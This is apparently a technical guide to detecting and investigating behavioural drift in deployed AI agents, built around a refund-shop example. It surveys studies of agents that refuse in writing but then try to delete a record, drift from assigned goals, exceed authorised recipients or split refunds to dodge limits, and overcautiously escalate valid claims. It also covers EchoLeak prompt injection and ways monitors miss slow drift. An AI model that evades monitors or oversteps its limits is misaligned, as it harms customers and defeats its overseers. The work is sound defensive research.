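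In the simulation, a threshold that should have flagged 5% of sound top-tier agents flagged about 90%. The error is so large because the score combines noise from the 128 numbers in each embedding. Much of that noise averages out, so these agents have similar scores, and a 50% increase in score pushes nearly all of them past the threshold. The shop's index uses only three shares, so it varies much more around its average, and the same mismatch would raise its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

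The shortcut can also make a threshold too lenient. Narayanan and Nagaraj require only 50 approved runs for the lowest tier, so each half has 25 runs and is noisier than any sample scored in service. The threshold was 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one agent that had drifted received only a mild warning.

Their correction is to draw 500 runs and 100 runs with replacement, as in the shop's procedure, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then apply the threshold in two stages:

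- If the score is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, the agent keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning.
- If the score is above 1.5 times the threshold, or if nobody has resolved a milder warning within a set number of days, the system takes the agent out of service. It also blocks every agent that depends on its output.

This division makes sense because a person can read a few traces in an hour, but an agent that the system has taken out of service must pass its full set of approval tests again. The shop could likewise read traces at 0.04 and require approval for every refund at 0.06. Setting the second threshold at 1.5 times the first is a convention, and each operator should check that factor against its own resampled scores.

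With the corrected threshold, all 10 steady agents in a simulated group of 17 scored between 0.6 and 0.9 times their thresholds, and the 7 that had drifted scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times theirs. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because the drift was large and the "reasoning" consisted of random vectors, not text from a language model. No agent scored between 1 and 1.5 times its threshold, so the simulation never tested the milder warning. It was also a single run, and at the false-alarm rates that Narayanan and Nagaraj chose for the three tiers, even a perfectly calibrated system would flag at least one of the ten steady agents in almost half of such runs.

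They also warn that the method can underestimate noise when similar sessions come in clusters. For the refund agent, a lorry accident could lead to a hundred damaged-parcel claims in two days. Drawing sessions one at a time would scatter those claims across all the imitation windows, so none would look as odd as the real days did. Drawing whole days at a time would preserve the clusters, but requires a baseline covering many days.

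### Waiting for more evidence

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several high scores in a row, as the Agent Stability Index does by requiring three. If a steady agent exceeds the threshold in 5% of windows and the windows are independent, requiring three in a row reduces false alarms from one in 20 windows to about one in 8,400.

Requiring three high scores in a row delays the alarm. Suppose the agent has changed, and each window now has a 60% chance of exceeding the threshold. The first high score comes after 1.7 windows on average, but the first run of three takes about nine. Requiring two high scores in the last three windows is a reasonable compromise. A steady agent meets this rule less than 1% of the time, and the changed agent meets it 65% of the time once three windows have passed.

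These calculations fail if the windows overlap. Many monitoring systems recompute a score after every new action. With a window of 200 actions, three consecutive windows then share 198 actions, so their scores are practically one measurement. If chance pushes one score over the threshold, it will probably push the other two over as well. The shop should count only windows that share no sessions, or resample long stretches of baseline data and apply the whole rule to them, including the requirement for repetition.

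A cumulative alarm makes better use of a series of windows, because the high windows don't have to be consecutive. The shop could keep a running total that starts at 1, multiply it by 4.8 after each window above the 5% threshold, and multiply it by 0.8 after each window below. For a steady agent the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. The shop would raise the alarm when the total reaches 20. Two high windows in a row are enough, since 4.8 × 4.8 is about 23, and so are three among ten.

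*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses the same kind of total for an alarm that operators can check after every step of an agent's run. It relies on Ville's inequality. If each factor averages at most 1 while the agent is steady, regardless of what came before, the chance that the total will ever reach 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. A cut-off of 20, which is 1/0.05, therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% over the agent's entire life. If the shop instead checks a steady agent against a 5% threshold in each of 60 windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%.

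The total's practical weakness is that it shrinks while the agent is steady. After 30 quiet windows it is about 0.001, and it would then take seven high windows in a row to trigger the alarm. Operators can restore a quick response by stopping the total from falling below 1, but then they lose the lifetime guarantee and have to find the cut-off by resampling.

Solozobov tests a running total with a cut-off of 20 on a credit-scoring model trained on loans from 2008. The total rises for each yearly window in which a composite of four measures is above a set level, and falls otherwise. Solozobov calls this a heuristic, so the 5% figure isn't guaranteed. The total reached 26.74 by 2018 on the original data, without any artificial degradation. The alarm was correct in the sense that borrowers and lending standards had changed a great deal. But the composite had reached its maximum in 2012 and stayed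 there, so after that it gave the same value whether or not artificial degradation was added to the natural changes. An operator would have needed to look at the separate measures to notice the difference.

### False alarms against delay

The shop can test an alarm on changes of known size before relying on it. It takes windows of baseline sessions, replaces some escalations with refunds, and counts how many altered windows score above the threshold. The agent issues refunds in 50% of baseline sessions. The table gives approximate results for rises to 60% and 70%, assuming the 1,000-session baseline used above.

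| Window | False-alarm rate per window | False alarms per 10,000 sessions | Chance that one full window reveals a rise to 60% | Chance that it reveals a rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions | 1% | 1 | 25% | 91% |
| 100 sessions | 5% | 5 | 48% | 98% |
| 400 sessions | 1% | 0.25 | 79% | Almost 100% |

A lower threshold nearly doubles the chance of noticing the smaller rise in one window, but it causes five times as many false alarms. The longer window is better in every column, but it takes four days to fill, which is three days too long if the agent suddenly starts to approve every claim. The shop could use both window lengths at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so that it can detect large changes within a day using the short window and smaller changes later using the long one.

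Published tests rarely include enough information to draw up such a table. The adaptive monitor described by Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, comes closest. It combines about 15 measurements into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. It then makes two checks:

- It compares each score with a moving average in which the newest value has a weight of 0.25, and flags the score if the gap is unusually large.
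- It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of scores is, given how they normally vary together. In the shop, look-ups and refunds both rise on busy days. A day with many refunds and few look-ups would be odd even if each number on its own was ordinary.

Shukla tested the monitor on simulated streams of events in which agents began to depart from their instructions, with ten runs for each method.

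| Method | Average delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Both checks | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The combined monitor was faster and gave fewer false alarms than the other methods, which is possible because it uses more information. Operators still have to trade false alarms against speed and detection. Shukla reports that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but lengthened the delay. With each method set to detect 95% of anomalies of all types, the combined monitor's false-positive rate rose to 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds. An operator should therefore not expect 95% detection with 0.9% false alarms.

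Some of the paper's figures conflict. The table implies that the combined monitor saved 6.7 seconds compared with fixed thresholds, and Shukla reports a saving of 7.5 seconds for safety violations. But elsewhere Shukla reports savings of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of anomaly. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a workplace assistant in real use, and two people labelled the anomalies, but the paper gives no separate results for these events.

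Shukla writes that the moving averages respond well to gradual drift, but they share the weakness of other rolling baselines. If a score climbs steadily, its gap from the moving average settles at three times the rise per step, so a slow enough climb would never trigger an alarm.

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe a system they developed in the model-risk department of the bank Barclays. One of its six components is a drift detector, which keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the agent's recent events with it. A persistent deviation leads to closer monitoring or human review. The complete system detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 invented scenarios, but this figure is hard to apply to drift because the team did not test the detector separately. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the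 monitoring logs and calculated the results.

Most of the harmful scenarios involved attacks such as planted instructions or poisoned data, so a high detection rate doesn't show how well MI9 notices an agent whose habits are changing. The evaluation also gives no figure for detection delay, in time or actions. The closest figure is that 67% of violations had some warning sign at least one event earlier.

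Two later methods from 2026, Narayanan and Nagaraj's resampling procedure and Opoku and Banahene's cumulative alarm, control false alarms more carefully than these two monitors do. But their tests also used simulations or scripted agents, so we still know little about how often such alarms go off in ordinary service.

### How many alarms are real

If harmful changes are rare, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 windows contain harmful behaviour, and the detector flags 90% of those and 2% of the others. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones.

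| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful windows | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other windows | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, about 4%, are real. If each alarm takes twenty minutes to check, staff will spend about 70 hours to find nine harmful windows. That may be worthwhile if a harmful window costs thousands of pounds, but not if it costs fifty.

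Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection, because even perfect detection would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

Drift is easier to detect reliably than isolated incidents because it lasts. If the ten harmful windows come one after another, the shop can require two high scores in the last three windows before raising an alarm. Chance would then produce about 12 false alarms in 10,000 windows instead of 200, assuming independent windows, and the rule would still flag eight or nine of the ten harmful ones. About 40% of alarms would be real. If the harmful windows were scattered, the same rule would miss nearly all of them.

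Because of the base rate, MI9's false-positive figure is also a poor guide to how it would perform in service. Wang and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the number of detections claimed. They report 0.0121 in a row labelled as a percentage, so it could mean 1.2% or 0.012%. Suppose it is 1.2%. Only 362 of the 1,033 scenarios were harmless, so there were few opportunities for false alarms. If each scenario counted once, the alarm in the table above, with its 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, would also score 1.2% on this test, even though 96% of its alarms in the shop would be false.

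Snowflake, a company that sells a platform for storing and analysing data, has published a rare count from real use. Its detector reads the ordered traces of agents inside the company. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
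| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unsettled sessions turned out to be real, the share would be only 8%. Much of the authorised work looked dangerous because it involved security reviews, permission checks or troubleshooting.

The 3.4% is close to the 4% in the worked example by coincidence, and it doesn't establish a typical rate for drift alarms. Snowflake was looking for people who misuse agents to attack computer systems, not for changes from a baseline. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many harmful ones the detector missed. Snowflake says the results don't measure accuracy in service, but they do make it plausible that an operator will have to examine dozens of harmless cases for each real one and should plan for that before switching an alarm on.

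### Limiting risk instead of drift

What the shop ultimately wants is fewer bad refunds, and it can set a threshold for those directly. Opoku and Banahene's ToolChain-CRC decides whether to let each session finish or to intervene, for example by passing the case to a person. In the shop it would work as follows:

1. Each step of a session receives a risk score from 0 to 1. An order look-up that returned incomplete data might score 0.3.
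2. A formula combines the scores: 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over all steps. Three steps at 0.1 give 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27, so several small doubts add up.
3. People check a set of past sessions and record which ones really failed.
4. The shop chooses the largest share of sessions that it will allow to fail without intervention. It then finds the highest cut-off for the combined score that would have kept past sessions within this limit.

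The shop counts the failures that a cut-off would have let through in *n* checked sessions, adds 1, and divides by *n* + 1. The result must not exceed the limit. With 499 checked sessions and a limit of 2%, the shop can choose the highest cut-off that lets through no more than nine failures. The limit is then guaranteed to hold on average for new sessions, provided that they resemble the checked ones.

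Opoku and Banahene tested ToolChain-CRC on a scripted agent that answers questions from text passages and sometimes uses a counting tool. They then made the task much harder, with more misleading passages and more questions that required the tool. With a limit of 0.08, a rule based only on the final answer let through failures at a rate of 0.355. ToolChain-CRC kept the rate to 0.055, but it intervened in 86% of sessions.

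That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the paper defines the failure rate as a share of all sessions, including those in which the system intervened. Only about 14% of sessions went through without intervention. If the experiment followed this definition, a failure rate of 5.5% across all sessions means that about 40% of the sessions without intervention failed. A shop using this method should therefore also track the failure rate among the refunds that the agent completes.

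Operators using this method still need to monitor drift, because if customers, tools or the agent's behaviour change, the checked sessions no longer represent new ones and the guarantee becomes approximate. Opoku and Banahene measure how much current sessions differ from the checked ones, and how many checked sessions are similar enough to inform the current decision. If the shop has checked 1,000 sessions but only 20 involve a broken kettle, its cut-off for broken kettles depends on about 20 cases. When the difference is large or there are few similar sessions, they advise the operator to intervene more often and check new sessions.

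They also warn that "a low drift score in a poor feature space can be misleading". The features are the measurements that go into the score, and action shares, for instance, don't show whether refunds went to the wrong customers. Resampling can't correct this, because it only sets the threshold for the measurements the shop has already chosen. The shop can test for such gaps by doubling the refund amounts in some baseline windows, swapping the recipients in others, and checking whether the score changes.

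## Why the score cannot tell caution from recklessness

A well-calibrated alarm can show that the refund agent has changed, but not whether the change could lose the shop money or only take up staff time. In the changed week, refunds fell to 10% of actions and escalations rose to 40%, which looks as if the agent became more cautious. In the reverse case, refunds would rise to 40% and escalations would fall to 10%.

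### Opposite changes with identical scores

| | Baseline | Cautious week | Reckless week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Refunds | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Escalations | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Population stability index | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Chi-squared statistic for 200 actions | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts score, no rules broken | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

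The two weeks have different consequences. Suppose customers sent the same requests in all three periods and, as in the earlier example, 70 of every 100 deserved a refund. In the cautious week, staff handle 30 extra cases, which take five hours at ten minutes each. In the reckless week, the agent pays 80 refunds when only 70 customers deserved one, so at least 10 payments are wrong. At the earlier average of £33 per refund, the shop loses at least £330.

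The scores match because each formula measures a distance, which is never negative and so can't show the direction of a change. The formulas also ignore the actions' names, so the scores can't reflect what a refund or an escalation does. Edit distance has the same limitation, since replacing a refund with an escalation counts as one edit, and so does the reverse.

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the baseline and the recent window leaves the result unchanged. As a result, an agent that becomes too cautious gets the same score as one that recovers from the same excess of caution.

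The two weeks tie exactly only because refunds and escalations have equal shares in the baseline. If the baseline had 30% refunds and 20% escalations, the same 15-point shifts would give a stability index of 0.188 for the cautious week and 0.269 for the reckless one. With 20% refunds and 30% escalations, the two values swap, because the index is higher for the week in which the rarer action becomes even rarer, whichever action that is.

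### When the cautious agent scores worse

A composite score can even rate the cautious week as worse than the reckless one, rather than equal to it. Suppose the shop has ten equally weighted rules, including a soft rule that customers should get a decision within an hour. In the cautious week, requests wait for staff and the agent breaks this rule, which raises its rule shortfall by 0.10. In the reckless week, the agent decides quickly, looks up every order first and keeps every refund below £100, so it breaks none of the ten rules.

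As in the earlier calculation with one broken rule in ten, the cautious agent scores about 0.075 and the reckless agent about 0.015. The safer agent looks five times worse, and an alarm set at 0.05 would go off only in the cautious week. The framework's reliability index, on which higher is better, also favours the reckless agent, at almost 1 compared with about 0.85 for the cautious one.

Changing the weights can't correct this. Both weeks have the same divergence, so the gap between their scores is 0.10 times the weight on rules. If that weight is zero, the weeks tie, and with any positive weight the cautious week scores worse.

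The rule component does have a direction, because only breaches raise it. Bhardwaj (2026), who introduced the framework in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, blames drift on the lack of a formal specification of how agents should behave, and a fuller set of rules would help here. But software can check a time limit much more easily than whether a claim is genuine, so a list of automatic checks will tend to include more rules about procedure than about judgement. A careful agent that takes longer may break more of these rules.

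### Signals with two readings

Operators cannot reliably infer the direction of drift from refusals, blocked calls, escalations or human corrections, because each can rise for a reassuring reason or a worrying one.

| What rises | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The agent turns down more invalid claims | It turns away customers who deserve a refund |
| Blocked calls | The shop lowered a limit yesterday | The agent keeps trying to exceed its authority |
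| Escalations | The agent hands over doubtful claims it used to approve | It hands over clear claims and swamps the staff |
| Human corrections | Staff check more of its work | It makes more mistakes |

A fall in blocked calls is just as ambiguous. The agent could have stopped attempting refunds above £100, or it could now be splitting a £120 refund into two payments of £60. Human corrections can also rise simply because staff check more refunds, so it is hard to accept Rath's description of human intervention as the ultimate indicator of drift.

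Refusals are also unreliable when the shop counts only what the agent writes. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models tools to read and write files and run code, then asked them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in writing, but four of those six then made tool calls. In one logged run, an agent called the request unethical and illegal, repeatedly read the patient database, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The test ran each model only once, on one task, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so it gives little idea of how often current agents do this.

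Yu and colleagues also scored the agents' actions. An agent got full marks for making no tool calls on this task and on two ethical dilemmas, including a request to inflate a company's reported profit to save jobs. That standard is right when even reading the data would be wrong. For example, if a customer in the shop asks for a neighbour's purchase history, the agent should refuse without looking it up.

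Making no tool calls is weak evidence of good judgement. Mistral-7B did not refuse to delete the record, yet it got full marks because it made no call. An agent that failed to produce a valid tool call would get the same mark. For the study's legitimate task, calculating an average profit from a spreadsheet, the researchers instead gave full marks for safe actions that modified nothing. If the shop applied the no-calls standard to ordinary refund requests, an agent that did nothing would get full marks.

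### A steady score over unsafe conduct

A measure can also stay steady while the agent does harm. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied agents that give financial advice. They replayed conversations with ten users, each with 23 decisions. For each decision, the agent used tools to fetch market data and news, then recommended three to five stocks from a list of ten. The researchers ran each conversation once with accurate tools and once with manipulated ones, whose changes included false risk scores and biased headlines.

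The study measured quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard score for ranked lists that is higher when the most relevant items are near the top. Across seven models, NDCG with the manipulated tools was 0.99 to 1.25 times its value with the accurate ones. Yet stocks too risky for the user's stated tolerance appeared in 65% to 93% of turns.

Those percentages overstate the manipulation's effect. Even with accurate tools, unsuitable stocks appeared in 46% to 78% of turns, partly because a shortlist drawn from only ten stocks often includes one that is too risky. But a measure that gives more weight to worse mismatches still rose for every model, so the manipulation did make the advice less suitable.

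The table orders the models by drift, which here means how far the recommendations differed between the paired runs. The safety-penalised quality ratio uses a version of NDCG that deducts marks for unsuitable stocks.

| Model | Drift | Quality ratio | Safety-penalised quality ratio | Severity-weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.301 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.49 |
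| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.399 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.402 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.57 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.404 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 1.60 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.670 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.06 |

Ministral drifted most but had the least severe violations, so an operator who ranked these models by drift would have worried most about the one with the mildest violations. But Ministral also lost the largest share of its own safety-penalised quality. The two results are compatible because the severity column shows how unsafe the advice was, whereas the ratio shows the change from the accurate run. An operator needs both, since an agent can become much worse and still be less harmful than one that was bad from the start.

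In a sense, these agents had not changed their behaviour. They trusted their tools in both runs, but the tools began to supply false information. The refund agent could fail in the same way if its look-up tool started to mix up delivery records. It could then refund customers whose parcels arrived intact and escalate the claims of customers whose parcels broke. It would still break none of its ten rules, and if its shares stayed at 50%, 25% and 25%, its drift score would be zero.

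The agents provided little protection against bad data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the false risk scores in about 5 of 230 turns and relied on them anyway. A monitor compared each reported risk score with the true one and flagged differences of more than one point on a five-point scale. It caught every case of the full manipulation. But when Wu and colleagues kept every change within one point and left the headlines unchanged, the monitor caught nothing, and the violations were almost as severe (1.55, compared with 1.65 under the full manipulation).

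*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, tested further remedies. Asking the agent to verify its own answer failed because the check used the same false data. Another check flagged the manipulation in at least 99% of turns with one leading model, but that model's recommendations became no more suitable overall. *Sell Me This Stock* recommends checking suitability against data that the agent cannot influence. In the shop, that would mean comparing a sample of refunds with the courier's records rather than the look-up tool's output.

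### Separating wrongful action from wrongful inaction

One way to show the direction of drift is to measure harmful actions and harmful failures to act separately. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) does this with an agent that manages a simulated share portfolio. In one version, the agent's goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for a set period. The researchers then measured how well it returned to its original goal.

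- **Drift through action** compares the share of the budget that the agent invested in low-emission stocks with the share in a baseline run. If it invested 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2.
- **Drift through inaction** compares how much of the final portfolio still consists of high-emission stocks that the agent should have sold. If these make up 5% of the portfolio in the baseline run and 35% in the test, the score is 0.3.

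An agent that does better than the baseline on either measure scores zero on that measure. Arike and colleagues argue that only movement away from the assigned goal is a safety concern.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift through action in 240 runs, but in the hardest version its score for inaction reached 0.72. Averaging the two scores would have given 0.36, and a monitor of purchases alone would have detected no drift. All four models date from 2024, so the amount of drift may differ in current agents, but a monitor that watches only what an agent does will miss drift through inaction in any model.

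The shop can apply the same idea to its three periods by counting refunds on invalid claims as wrongful actions and escalations of valid claims as wrongful inaction. It then subtracts the baseline rate and sets negative results to zero. The table shows the best case for the reckless agent, in which it refunded every valid claim.

| Per 100 sessions | Baseline | Cautious week | Reckless week |
|---|---|---|---|
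| Valid claims refunded | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Invalid claims refunded | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Valid claims escalated | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Invalid claims escalated | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrongful-action score | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wrongful-inaction score | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The difference between the two weeks is now visible. But to see it, the shop had to know which claims were valid, which the action shares don't show. Staff learn whether an escalated claim is valid by handling it. For refunds the agent issued itself, someone has to check a sample, and a small sample may miss the bad ones. If 10 of the 80 refunds from the reckless week were bad and the shop checks only 10 of the 80, it has about a one in four chance of finding no bad refunds.

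Replacing negative results with zero also biases the score upward. Suppose the shop tracks rises in the share of sessions that end in a refund. For a steady agent, that share varies by about five points from one set of 100 sessions to the next. Rises and falls would normally cancel out, but if every fall counts as zero, the score averages about two points even without drift. The resampling procedure used for other thresholds can account for this.

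The measures also depend on the agent's assigned goal. Arike and colleagues ran some tests with the goals reversed, so buying a profitable, high-emission company counted as drift in one version and obedience in the other. Under pressure from emails and news articles, agents drifted in both versions. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the action scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. An operator therefore can't assume an agent will always drift towards the same kind of behaviour.

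### Counting only moves towards unsafe values

A directional measure can also cover a call's arguments. Dabas and colleagues, who studied stored notes about users, marked in advance which argument values would be worse in each scenario and counted only moves towards those values. Across the eight models, the rate of these moves was 0.33 to 0.78 higher with notes that revealed an irrelevant trait than with neutral notes.

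This measure ignores harmless changes, which makes it much more informative than a count of all changed arguments. The subtraction also removes changes that any stored note might cause. But the measure detects only the kinds of harm that the researchers marked. For example, an agent that demanded approval for every trivial step would get a perfect score if nobody had listed excessive approval as a worse value.

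The team also examined real tools. In an artificial test, they got an agent to change a code repository from private to public, which would have exposed health-related software, and to lower the priority of work on fraud from high to low. Neither value is always unsafe, so the label has to apply to the value and the task together. Public is correct for a project the company wants to share, and low is correct for a spelling mistake on a website.

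An automatic scan of 6,062 tools flagged 608 as having arguments that might drift in this way. When the researchers tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, they caused drift in 42 of the flagged ones and 3 of the unflagged ones. There were nine times as many unflagged tools, so if the same rates held throughout, about 510 flagged and 330 unflagged tools would be susceptible, and the scan would miss nearly 40% of all susceptible tools. The estimate of 330 is rough because it is based on only three cases. Still, an operator who monitors only the arguments that look dangerous would probably miss many others that can drift.

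In the shop, the amount of a refund is an obvious argument to monitor. A score that counted only increases would catch an agent that refunds too much, but it would miss one that refunds £20 for a £38 kettle, which saves the shop money and cheats the customer.

### Weighting by severity

Directional scores still count all errors of one kind equally. The shop could instead estimate what each error costs. If a needless escalation costs £4 in staff time, the 30 extra ones in the cautious week cost £120, compared with £330 for the 10 wrong refunds in the reckless week.

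This ranking depends on the cost of an escalation. At £11 per escalation, the two weeks cost the same. If slow decisions drive customers away and the true cost is £15, the cautious week costs £450 and is the more expensive one. "Cautious" here means careful with the shop's money, which doesn't guarantee that the shop or its customers are better off.

In *AgentDrift*, the safety penalty revealed a fall in quality that the ordinary score had missed. A score that accounted for each user's attitude to risk when ranking stocks also missed it, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.24. Wu and colleagues conclude that only an explicit penalty for unsafe items allows the score to detect the fall. That is plausible, but the penalty worked because the researchers had each stock's true risk score and each user's stated tolerance. An adviser's live monitoring system would have to get this information from a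 source other than the manipulated tools.

A severity weight also can't correct a faulty definition of harm. If the shop counts only money lost, a polite refusal of a valid £38 claim costs it nothing and looks like good performance. The shop should therefore include the customer's loss in the weight.

### Measuring before the harm occurs

Wrong payments and unsuitable advice appear in the data only after the damage is done. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) also measured an earlier stage. It simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 415 contacts, where an agent had to email performance updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main test, only 14 people met all three conditions. A manager then sent messages asking for more recipients, but never gave permission to relax the conditions.

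Voroshilov distinguishes "query drift", in which the agent searches for people outside the authorised group, from "action drift", in which it contacts them. The agent's instructions listed the three conditions. After three messages from the manager, it had widened its search in all 15 runs, but it contacted unauthorised people in only 2. Monitoring sent emails would therefore have revealed a problem in 13% of runs, while monitoring searches would have revealed one in every run.

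With six messages and the full instructions, the agent contacted unauthorised people in 4 of 15 runs. With the same messages but instructions that described only a general role in client communications, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it emailed 220 people. The abstract compares those 13 runs with 2 under the full instructions, but the 2 came from the test with three messages. The like-for-like comparison is 13 against 4, which is still a large difference.

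On its own, a wider search is debatable evidence of danger. Voroshilov argues that in every run the agent had gathered what it needed to commit an offence. But an agent might also search more widely to show its manager that the remaining contacts are ineligible, and across 30 runs this agent wrote 108 passages identifying and rejecting doubtful records. It widened its search in all 15 runs, so the searches also don't distinguish the 2 that ended in a breach. They are better evidence that an agent is under pressure than that it will commit a breach.

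In another test, the request was for more persuasive content instead of more recipients. In 17 of 20 runs, the agent opened a sales presentation that it was not supposed to use, but it never put promotional material in an email. For an operator, an attempt that goes no further is closer to a near miss than an incident. It may justify reading the trace, but stopping the agent would usually be excessive.

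Voroshilov also checked for other causes before attributing failures to drift. Even without pressure, each run included one to five recipients whose eligibility could not be confirmed because their duplicate records conflicted. In some runs, the agent made up to 50 clients' addresses visible to every recipient. Both are real failures, but the study doesn't count them as drift because neither involves a search for unauthorised people.

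*SafetyDrift* (2026) proposes to predict violations from the steps that precede them. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches customer records, reads emails that contain personal details and saves the data to a file. Each step is reasonable, but sharing the file could expose those details. The method models a session as a series of states, with a probability for each move between them, and treats a violation as a state that the session cannot leave. It then estimates how likely the session is to reach that state.

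Unlike a distance, such a forecast can distinguish a change toward harm from a change away from it, because it estimates the chance of a specific violation. Someone must define that violation and supply enough past sessions to estimate its chance. If the agent has changed since those sessions, the estimate may be wrong just when the operator needs it.

### Deciding in advance which direction is unsafe

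All these repairs require someone to specify what would make the agent's behaviour worse. The shop can do this in a short table covering its main types of request, assuming each refund is within the agent's limit.

| Request | Unsafe change | Needlessly cautious change |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods, with a clear photograph | Refunding more than the customer paid | Escalating instead of refunding |
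| Changed mind, within the returns period | Refunding before the goods come back | Escalating once the goods have arrived |
| "Never arrived", but the courier has a signature | Refunding instead of escalating | Refusing to escalate |

Escalation is a mistake in the first row and correct in the last, so escalations can't all be given the same label. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* supports this approach, because its task descriptions cover the user's authority and the evidence the agent must consult, as well as the acceptable outcomes.

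The labels need an owner and a date because policies change. When the shop extended its returns period from 30 days to 60, refunding a request made on day 45 became correct. Under the old labels, an agent that adopted the new policy would seem to have become reckless. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* suggests keeping limits that change often in a separate document with its own version number, so that staff can update them without rewriting every description.

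Operators also need to write labels for their own circumstances. In Voroshilov's study, the agent ignored the investor condition with one set of contacts and the consent condition with another, although its model and instructions were the same. Marketing without consent can lead to a prison sentence in Hong Kong, so the two errors would need different weights. Voroshilov says the agent gave up whichever condition was easiest to relax. That doesn't fit the first set very well, because dropping consent would have added more people. Operators should therefore not rely on this explanation to predict which condition an agent will ignore.

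No table of labels will cover every new behaviour. If the refund agent starts to offer discount codes, which the shop has not labelled, the directional scores will stay at zero however many codes it gives away, but the undirected divergence score will rise as soon as the codes appear. The shop should therefore keep the undirected score to detect unanticipated changes, and have a person decide what a new action means before labelling it.

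## Investigating an alarm

In both the cautious week and the reckless week, the refund shop's alarm goes off with the same stability index, 0.208. Someone then has to work out from the traces what happened. The investigation has nine steps:

1. Preserve the traces and whatever is needed to interpret them.
2. Find which component measure moved, and in which type of request.
3. Check for changes in versions, tools, stored notes and the mix of tasks.
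4. Draw sessions from the part that shifted and from a comparison group that did not.
5. Read each session alongside its task and the permissions in force at the time.
6. Classify it as legitimate adaptation, excess caution, unsafe conduct or a fault outside the agent.
7. Where possible, replay some sessions with one suspected cause removed.
8. Decide what to do about the agent.
9. Use the labels to improve the score.

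### Preserving the records

The shop should first copy the week's sessions and its baseline sessions to a place where the agent cannot edit them, because traces can disappear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers have agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stores nothing. It recommends keeping complete logs for a set period and extending that period when an investigation becomes necessary.

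| Records that Ezell and colleagues recommend | Examples | Question they can answer in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, tool results, written reasoning, actions, times | What did the agent know when it paid? |
| System documentation | Versions, settings, change logs | Did an update come before the shift? |
| Tool information | Tool version, errors, state before and after a call | Did the look-up return complete data? |

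The data a tool returns can change after the agent uses it, so the shop needs a record of what the look-up returned at the time. An investigator who looks up an order today may see that the customer's parcel has come back, although it was still in the post when the agent paid the refund.

Without such records, an investigator can often establish what happened but not why. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether Copilot mistook them for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures might need different fixes.

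### Finding what moved and what changed

The shop splits the score into its component measures, then splits the refund share by type of request. Each week has 100 sessions, and half of them are about damaged goods, as in the baseline.

| Sessions that ended in a refund | Baseline | Cautious week | Reckless week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods (50 sessions) | 40 | 10 | 40 |
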